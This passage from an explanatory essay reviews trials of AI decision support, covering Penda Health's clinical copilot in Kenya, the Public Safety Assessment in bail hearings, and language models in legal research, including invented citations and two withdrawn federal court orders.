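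The main problem was under-reliance. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, so even if the officers responded wrongly to all of them, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice the panel considered good. Unlike the sepsis alerts in Michigan, this advice was mostly right, but officers still seldom followed all of it.

The panel may have been too harsh. An officer might have had a reason the record didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. It is also easy to follow only part of advice that has several parts, and advice can be appropriate but unimportant.

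Penda's earlier rollout suggests that coaching makes a difference. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025, when about half of the officers had the tool, and tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have received. In the first weeks the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so officers who saw the alerts were hardly acting on them.

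Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, told each one how they compared with their peers, and encouraged them to fill in records during the visit instead of afterwards. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it. Independent doctors who rated the records found 4.3% fewer treatment errors with the tool in the first month and 12.7% fewer after coaching began. Engineers also sped up the software in the meantime, which may explain some of the improvement. The randomised trial added no incentives to use the tool, which could be one reason officers so often departed from its advice.

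Coaching officers to clear red alerts has a risk, though, because an officer can clear an alert by following bad advice, and 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice were unsafe or inappropriate. Penda would do better to review a sample of cases and reward justified responses, including justified refusals to follow the advice.

The review of red alerts also says nothing about the problems for which the model raised no alert. The earlier study gives some idea, because its raters looked at visits that ended in every colour:

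| Final colour | Diagnosis errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were informative for diagnosis and treatment but almost uninformative for the choice of tests. The raters found an error in a third of the treatments with a green tick, so an officer who takes the tick as approval is trusting it too much. These percentages are approximate because the raters often disagreed. Their agreement on treatment errors scored 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

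OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that model performance is no longer the limiting factor. OpenAI sells the model and funded the earlier study, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The red alerts support the conclusion, because most of the advice was good and officers didn't fully use it. But the green ticks suggest that the model could still be improved.

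### Why better records didn't bring better outcomes

In the trial, the panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had the AI. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the notes.

These process measures assess what clinicians do, not what happens to patients. Because the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, a note can improve more than the care does. Hiding from the panel which group a note came from doesn't solve this. More specific measures showed no significant benefit in the choice of antibiotics for patients with fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the detection of high blood pressure and malnutrition, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running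 the model cost 4 cents.

Even a real reduction in errors may barely change outcomes in primary care. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, who points out that many of the conditions get better by themselves.

The two Kenyan studies together give a rough estimate of how many treatment failures the AI tool could prevent. The earlier study's figures imply that raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI, while treatment failed in only about 2% of visits in the trial. Even if every failure came from a treatment error, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. After coaching, the tool prevented errors in about 7 visits per 100. If those errors were as likely as others to lead to failure, preventing them would avert about 2.5 failures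 per 1,000 patients. This effect is within the trial's plausible range but far too small for the trial to detect. The tool would prevent more failures if it mostly caught the dangerous errors.

The trial's size was enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Hospitalisation and death matter more to patients, but they are much rarer, affecting 17 patients without the AI and 14 with it. For a standard trial, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

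n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. Suppose the AI cut hospitalisations and deaths by 30%, from 3.6 to 2.5 per 1,000. Then p is about 0.003 and d is 0.0011, so each group needs about 40,000 patients. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The researchers allowed for this by planning for 1.5 times as many patients, which brings the total to about 120,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that about 139,000 people would be necessary.

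At the trial's pace of recruitment, enrolling 120,000 patients would take nearly three years, and by then the model would be long out of date. The Swedish mammography trial could recruit on that scale because it was part of an existing screening programme. In primary care, it would be cheaper to study patients at higher risk, such as young infants with a fever, because bad outcomes are more common among them.

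The trial may also have underestimated the tool's benefit because some officers in the group without it had probably been using it until a few days before. Penda's earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began enrolling patients on 22 April. During the rollout, the share of visits in which the tool raised a red alert at its first check fell from 45% to 35% among officers who had it, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. If officers in the comparison group kept those habits, they performed better than officers who had never used AI. Such a lasting improvement would be the opposite of the deskilling suspected in the Polish colonoscopy study.

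### Newer models

All these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that newer general-purpose models beat specialised clinical products. In realistic healthcare scenarios, a GPT model scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, scored 62.6%. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) had models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 choose what to ask 150 simulated patients, and compared them with eight doctors. Neither comparison includes doctors working with the AI, so neither shows how much a better model would help patients when doctors use it. Doctors are no more likely to follow good advice because it comes from a better model, though ignoring it would do more harm.

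The arrangement that did worst in the trials, in which doctors consult a chatbot whenever they choose, is becoming widely available. OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians free to verified medical professionals in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). Doctors who use it this way are in much the same position as those in the first trial by Goh and colleagues, though with more experience and a better model. A hospital could add the missing procedure by asking doctors to write down a diagnosis before they open the chatbot and to leave that diagnosis out of their first question.

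In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's chatbot AMIE interviewed patients of an American clinic by text before their appointments and suggested possible diagnoses to them. Its diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it couldn't see the patients' records. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that supervising clinicians didn't have to stop any of the 98 conversations for safety, though they clarified clinical points in five.

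In 44 cases, the doctor could read the conversation before meeting the patient. This may save time and bring out worries that the patient would not otherwise have raised, but the doctor and the patient may then both have an AI's diagnosis in mind before the examination begins. The study could not show whether that leads to better decisions, because it was too small and had no suitable comparison group. A larger trial could withhold the AI's diagnoses from half of the doctors until they had recorded their own.

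## Risk scores for judges deciding on bail

American courts have used risk scores in bail decisions for years, so researchers know a fair amount about how judges respond to them. Establishing whether the judges or the scores are right is much harder, because a judge who keeps someone in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court if released. A doctor who rejects an AI's advice, by contrast, can usually find out later how the patient did.

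### What happens at a first hearing

In Dane County, Wisconsin, people still in custody after an arrest go before a court commissioner, who acts as the judge at this stage. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe hearings that typically lasted three to seven minutes. The prosecutor often spoke about the charges, the incident and the person's record. The public defender stressed anything favourable, such as a job or family in the county. The judge then chose between two main options:

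- With a signature bond, the person pays nothing to go home but can owe money after missing court.
- With cash bail, the person stays in jail unless they deposit the full amount. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money.

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a tool for informing this choice. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development, and Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, according to Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). It works like this:

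1. Court staff look up nine facts about the person's age, current charge and criminal history, including missed hearings. Race and gender are not among them.
2. A formula gives each fact a number of points, based on how strongly it was related to each outcome in past cases. The totals become two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A third total determines whether the person gets a warning flag for violence.
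3. A table that each county draws up for itself, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision.
4. The judge receives a printout and is free to ignore it.

This tool is much simpler than a language model, and a person could work out its scores by hand. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that most risk tools in criminal justice are of this kind. They suggest that machine learning adds little because a defendant's record contains only a few useful facts. In a review they cite, six pretrial tools, including the PSA, scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the ranking measure where 0.5 is chance.

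### Why some outcomes are missing

Suppose 100 people have the same PSA scores. A judge releases 70 of them, and 14 of those (20%) miss court. The other 30 might have missed court at a higher rate if released, because the judge may have detained them for a reason the PSA leaves out, such as a remark about leaving the state. If half of them would have missed court, the risk for the whole group is 29%. If the judge's reasons had no bearing on whether they would miss court, the group's risk may be 20%.

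Bail decisions are a clear example of the selective labels problem. The people who build risk scores and those who test them both have to learn from the defendants whom judges released. Courts have no equivalent of the cancer registry to fill in the missing outcomes.

Comparing judges is one way to reduce the problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who used cases randomly assigned to judges. If a strict judge releases 70 people in 100 and a lenient one releases 90, the lenient judge's records show how some of the people the strict judge would have detained behave when released. The researchers had to try different assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges detained.

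"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. In simulations, letting a machine-learning model make the decisions could have reduced missed hearings and other misconduct by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. However, that model is more complex than the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and it replaces the judge instead of advising.

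### The Wisconsin trial

Dane County tested what happens when the judge still decides. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, staff calculated the PSA for every case in the trial but gave the printout to the judge only in the even-numbered ones. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. An earlier version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts:

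| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Cases without the PSA | Cases with the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 69.9% of cases without the PSA and 75.5% with it, a small but statistically significant increase. The share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed (25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it). In both groups, the recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, calling for cash bail in more than a third of cases.

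Agreement with the PSA is only useful if the PSA is right. To measure that, the researchers classified each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would not be rearrested on a signature bond | Right | Wrong: needless bail |
| Would be rearrested on a signature bond | Wrong: missed rearrest | Counted as right |

They then gave the two errors different costs. A missed rearrest costs 1 and a needless bail costs c, so the average cost of a way of deciding is

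share of missed rearrests + c × share of needless bails

The researchers can't count needless bails, because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would have done if released on a signature bond. But random assignment lets them work out how the number of needless bails differs with and without the PSA. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has 1,000 cases. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 570 people who stay out of trouble, and with it, to 580. Because cases are assigned at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases ten more of them with the PSA, about ten fewer must have received needless bail.

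### How the algorithm did alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case. When the algorithm and the judge agreed, the decision would be the same whichever of them made it, so any comparison of the two depends on the cases where they disagreed.

In 195 of those cases, the judge gave a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail, so the outcomes are known. Suppose 50 of these people were rearrested, in line with the overall rate of 25%. Following the recommendations would have avoided 50 signature bonds that ended in rearrest, but imposed cash bail needlessly on the other 145 people.

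In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond, so nobody knows whether these people would have been rearrested without cash bail. If none would have been, the algorithm would have spared all 89 needless bail but still imposed 56 more needless bails than the judge overall (145 − 89). If all would have been, the algorithm would have missed 39 more rearrests than the judge (89 − 50).

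In this example, the judge imposes needless bail in fewer cases than the algorithm, whatever the truth about the 89, but either could miss more rearrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues used both groups to narrow the range of possibilities in the real data and found the same pattern. The algorithm alone would have imposed significantly more needless bail, while the difference in missed rearrests was generally not significant.

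Whether the judge or the algorithm did better overall depends on c, which is how many times as bad a needless bail is as a missed rearrest. The judge was clearly better if c is at least 1.78. Below that, the result was ambiguous, and the algorithm wasn't clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100. The paper's abstract says that replacing the judge yields worse performance, which is a little too strong for rearrests, because the overall result doesn't show which did better if the two errors are equally bad. The earlier version of the paper did find that the algorithm made significantly more errors for missed hearings and new violent crime when both kinds of error were weighted equally.

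Giving the judge the PSA made no significant difference to either error. This is disappointing, because in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people who were better than the AI usually gained from working with it. One possible reason is that the judge already had most of the PSA's information. The prosecutor usually brought a summary of the person's record, and the judge could look it up on a computer.

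The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It also would have imposed needless bail more often than the judge did. This shows little about what a current model could do with the whole case file.

### How far the result applies

Ben-Michael and colleagues compare decisions by the same judge with and without the PSA. This removes differences between judges, but if only a few judges take part, even a very large number of cases can't show how others would respond. As in medical trials that randomise cases, what a judge learns from the tool may also affect their decisions in cases without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) redistributed the trial's cases among simulated judges to study how such biases could change the estimate.

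The method also assumes that the PSA can affect a person's behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. But Greiner and colleagues report that, when the judge referred someone for supervision, the county's pretrial office normally used the recommended level of supervision if the case had a PSA and chose the level itself if it did not. If supervision affects whether people are rearrested, some of the difference between the groups does not come from the bail decision.

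The interim data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), uses a different method but supports the main conclusion. The PSA shifted decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the judge had the PSA and 58% when the judge didn't. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed or were accused of new crimes, against 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

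Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. First, the PSA separated risky from safe people poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, cash bail seemed to deter hardly anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If that is right, judges could have improved outcomes only slightly through their bail decisions, even if they had known exactly who would be rearrested.

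### Predicting who would benefit from bail

The second explanation exposes a weakness in the table of right and wrong decisions. It counts cash bail as right for anyone who would be rearrested on a signature bond, even if bail would have made no difference. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose considering what would happen under both decisions, which gives four types of people:

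| Type | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested if given cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary risk score puts "preventable" and "hopeless" people together, although bail helps only with the first. Suppose one person has a 50% risk of rearrest with or without bail, while another has a 20% risk without it and 5% with it. The risk score ranks the first person higher, but bail does more good for the second. If a rearrest costs 1 whenever it happens, bail is worthwhile only when

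risk without bail − risk with bail > cost of bail

The framework can also add a penalty for "regret", such as when a judge imposes bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe how a person would have behaved under a different decision, because each person receives only one. The researchers instead estimate average results by comparing similar cases, which works only if they know everything relevant that influenced the judge.

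That assumption is fairly plausible for their data, which come from a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from written files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the police account of each arrest.

The Utah judges were harsher than the PSA, the reverse of what happened in Wisconsin. We calculate from the published shares that when the PSA recommended release without bail, judges agreed in about 20% of cases when they hadn't seen the recommendation and 28% when they had. So whether the PSA makes a court harsher or more lenient depends on the local judges and the county's own table of recommendations. In Utah, decisions made with the PSA generally came out better when the researchers gave heavy weight to the harm of bail, but it was less clear which decisions were better once they considered what bail would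 prevent.

The paper offers a way to evaluate decisions, not a triage score that a court could use. To build one, a court would have to estimate how bail affects each kind of defendant, which requires much better evidence than predicting rearrest does.

### When judges overrule the score

Judges often overrule risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia, where a tool introduced in 2003 identified low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. When judges departed from its advice, age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black offenders tended to receive longer ones. The tool's influence also declined over time, which is evidence against the common fear that judges will gradually start following such advice automatically.

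Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that always following the tool would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, but slightly more reoffending. Because of the selective labels problem, the researchers had to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so this result is tentative. Even if it is correct, a judge who overruled the tool may have been weighing punishment against crime differently rather than predicting badly.

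Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that some judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations when they overrode them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the three researchers collected details that the algorithm didn't use, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness, an out-of-state address and a pretrial officer's recommendation, and trained models to predict the decisions of these judges and of the others. Adding the details improved the predictions for the better judges but made them worse for the others.

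The better judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses did little to predict misconduct. So the better judges seem to do well by noticing relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. The study covered only 62 judges, and it can't rule out that they also relied on something in the courtroom that nobody recorded.

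To use this finding, a court could ask judges to record a reason whenever they override a score. After a few hundred cases, it could check which reasons went with good results among the people released. It shouldn't simply tell judges to override scores less often, because that would also discourage the judges whose overrides help.

### What the score should predict

The PSA predicts missed hearings and new arrests, and neither is quite what a judge needs to know. In the Utah trial, a missed hearing counted when the court issued a warrant for it, so a person who forgot the date could count the same as one who fled. Someone who forgot may need only a text reminder, which Dane County began offering in 2017. A new arrest could be for any offence that carries a possible jail term, so the ordinary score for new crime doesn't show how much harm a release might do.

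The law may also restrict which risks a judge can consider. Greiner and colleagues explain that Wisconsin judges could set bail only as high as necessary to make the person return to court. They could impose other conditions to protect the public from serious harm, but could not raise the amount for that reason. Yet the PSA's bail recommendation partly reflects the risk of new crime. In their main results, Ben-Michael and colleagues also classify bail decisions as right or wrong according to rearrest, so a judge who followed the law on bail amounts could be counted as wrong.

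Even with a perfect prediction, a court must still decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, describes how local officials such as judges, prosecutors and public defenders choose what the tool recommends for each combination of scores. Those choices reflect local policy, so a judge can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. One Dane County judge, Nicholas McNamara, did roughly this when he reviewed bail decisions later in a case. He looked at the two numerical scores and the record behind them but paid little attention to the recommendation. He also mostly ignored the violence flag because he didn't know how the tool calculated it.

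### The case for and against scores

The best argument for scores is that judges are inconsistent. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In cases matched for similarity, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Simple rules based on facts such as age and previous warrants could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions, but the rules differed between magistrates. A defendant's chance of release therefore depended heavily on which magistrate was on duty. A shared score would at least give every magistrate the same starting point.

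Critics reply that justice requires attention to the individual, and the same study gives them some support. The researchers checked a sample of the decisions that none of their good models could explain against the hearing records. Every decision in the sample involved errors in the data, charges from outside the county, or details that the magistrate mentioned but the database lacked. Some of the apparent inconsistency between magistrates may have similar causes. These findings are a good reason to keep a judge who can correct the score, but they don't explain why two magistrates in the study disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

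A more serious objection is that arrest records reflect where police look for crime as well as who commits it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) examines COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and concludes that models like it worsen the racial bias already in their data. It also cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that found Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been wrongly rated higher risk.

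Defenders of such tools answer that unequal error rates can arise even when a score means the same thing for everyone. An invented example shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Share of high-risk people rearrested | 60% | 60% |
| Share of low-risk people rearrested | 20% | 20% |
| People not rearrested | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

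A high rating is equally reliable in both groups, but people who would not be rearrested are three times as likely to receive one if they are in group A. When the groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score can equalise both measures only in unusual cases.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the rearrest rates are themselves biased, so predicting them less accurately doesn't necessarily reduce public safety. This criticism of the target seems right, but there is no reliable record of who commits crimes, so it is also hard to prove that a corrected score predicts crime better. APPR, which promotes the PSA, cites a study in Fulton County, Georgia, that found no evidence that people of colour received scores higher than their actual outcome rates. Without such a record, however, the study can't detect bias in the arrests it uses as outcomes. Missed hearings are a better target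 in this respect, because they depend less on policing.

Supporters also hope that judges who see risk scores will detain fewer people. A review of 22 studies cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found lower incarceration where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) reports that New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, improved public safety while using jail less. Their reforms combined a risk tool with programmes such as community treatment, so the tool may not have caused these results. Arnold Ventures has acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the research behind its early claims of success in Lucas County, and it commissioned or cited a new analysis to replace them.

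If bail deters as few people as the Dane County estimate suggests, a court could release more defendants without using a risk score. A court that still wants the PSA should introduce it as Dane County did, withholding the printout in a random half of cases, and should decide beforehand how large a reduction in detention or missed hearings would justify keeping the PSA.

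## Language models in legal research and judgments

A language model can give a judge several pages of text that she could put into a ruling almost unchanged, whereas a bail score gives her one number to consider. When a lawyer or judge asks the model to research a question or draft a brief or opinion, it produces an argument and the past cases that support it. Some products first search a legal database and base the reply on what they find, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The lawyer or judge then edits and signs the text, and from then on is responsible for every citation and argument in it.

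In a survey of US federal judges, 22.4% said they used AI tools at least weekly, and legal research was the most common use (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026). Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, says his clerks used to spend up to an hour on a chronology that AI software produces instantly (Washington Post, quoted in Althouse, 2026).

### Why fluent text hides errors

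A language model's draft opinion is harder to check than a bail score. A score of 4 out of 6 is obviously an estimate, and a clerk can recalculate it from nine facts. A draft opinion makes dozens of claims in the same confident style, and any one can be wrong even if the rest are right. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of court cases involving AI-invented material, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that citations all follow the same format, so a model can easily produce a fake one that looks right. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to look it up.

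Careless research is also harder to notice in a model's polished prose, whereas a person who researches carelessly often writes carelessly too. In trials that the law firm Ashurst ran with 411 of its staff in 2023 and 2024, experts recognised all the human-written texts but misidentified half of the AI-written ones, according to City AM's *Landmark report reveals GenAI’s time-saving impact on legal work*. Judges in Poland who marked AI-written judgments for *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found serious errors of legal logic in them, and noted that such a text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

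### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) was the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer tools with 127 students. OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI retrieves legal sources. Each student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI. The six assignments were a client email, a legal memo, an analysis of a complaint, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to combine cases and a persuasive letter. Graders didn't know which tool a student had used. The figures below come from LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May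 Improve Law Student Performance*.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, where significant | 10–28% | 8–15% | – |
| Time saved, in five of six assignments | 12–28% | 14–37% | – |
| Invented facts or citations | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and Vincent AI made it less accurate in one assignment. This is awkward for a supervising lawyer, because the drafts look better without being more reliable.

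If every student finished, each column covers 254 pieces of work, so o1-preview's 11 inventions affected at most one piece in 23. The difference between three and four is too small to show that Vincent AI prevents inventions. The trial also doesn't show whether the students improved on the AI's work, because it didn't grade that work alone.

Giving a language model source documents to draw on reduces how often it invents material, but doesn't eliminate the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time, although both companies had advertised them as avoiding such errors. Those versions are now old, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out, but it also reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel,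 Thomson Reuters' current assistant. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that when experienced public defenders gave Google's NotebookLM a small set of relevant briefs and asked it 100 questions, 66% of the answers had problems. Some contained invented citations, while others missed a legal nuance or were incomplete.

Midwest Frontier AI describes a later trial in which about 100 law students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the outset or only for a final edit. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI, perhaps because they were tired or deferred to the AI too much. Lawyers should therefore recheck a draft after any AI edit.

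### Trials closer to the courtroom

When a debt collector sues in Los Angeles and the debtor doesn't respond, the collector can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a trial. Court lawyers have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

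They then built an assistant that handles each requirement in four steps:

1. It retrieves the pages most likely to be relevant.
2. The language model GPT-4.1 picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. Software looks for each one in the original file and discards any it can't find.
4. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites only the evidence that is left.

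The third step stops invented quotations from reaching the user, though the model can still draw a wrong conclusion from a real one. In a randomised trial with 66 law students, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Four of the seven requirements show the pattern:

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
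| Last payment date, and suit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant scored slightly higher than both the students alone and the AI alone. The advantage over the AI wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish synergy. The result still contrasts with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where people usually worsened the results of an AI that was better than they were. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which a person can verify an answer faster than she could find it, and checking a highlighted line in a 55-page file fits that description. But the trial didn't test the assistant without citations, so it can't show that the citations caused the higher scores.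 Students with the assistant caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

In the largest trial, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to one of three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. JudgeGPT is a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Judges trained to use it did so four times as much as those who got it with the general course.

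Pakistan publishes case totals by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts with more and fewer trained judges. A district with median exposure to the training resolved 1,848 (6.3%) more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. Appeals are only a rough measure of quality because they also depend on whether the losing party can afford to object. The training also led judges to make fewer open-ended legal queries, whose answers take a lot of work to verify, and more requests to improve text. Other courts could copy that part of the training whatever model they use.

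### Two withdrawn orders

On 30 June 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix. The opinion cited real cases, but Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025) reports that some of its quotations from them were fake and that it attributed a New Jersey decision to a New York court. Checking only that the cases existed would not have caught these errors. Defence lawyers pointed them out on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion. By then, plaintiffs in another lawsuit had cited it, according to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*.

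On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' federation. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked him to correct it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* says that orders by Wingate and another judge misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the cases and attributed fake quotations to defendants.

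Both judges explained themselves in October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to them. Neals (2025) said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against both the judge's policy and the school's. Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. In both courts, drafts normally go through several reviews, including citation checks, but in each case staff had posted an early draft before any of them. Neither judge explained in his letter how a draft could become a court order without those reviews.

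Neals has since written down his ban on using AI for research and drafting, and has tightened his review process. The written ban may not achieve much, since the intern had already broken two bans. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently, and staff must print and attach every cited case, which makes false quotations easy to find. The second clerk would also have to compare the draft with the case file to notice that it names someone who has no part in the lawsuit.

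### What the count of cases shows

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 cases on 17 May and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, an increase of about five a day. The October total included 1,492 cases in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill AI, which is the source for both October figures. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most cases involve people representing themselves. Professionals also cite nonexistent cases. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor cited one, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search.

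The count shows that the problem is widespread and that well-publicised penalties haven't stopped it. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, so the count can't be used to work out how often they contain invented material. The rise could come from more use of AI, more vigilant judges or both.

The true number of affected filings is certainly higher. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) adds that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every one they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. A separate British tracker by Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October but includes suspected ones.

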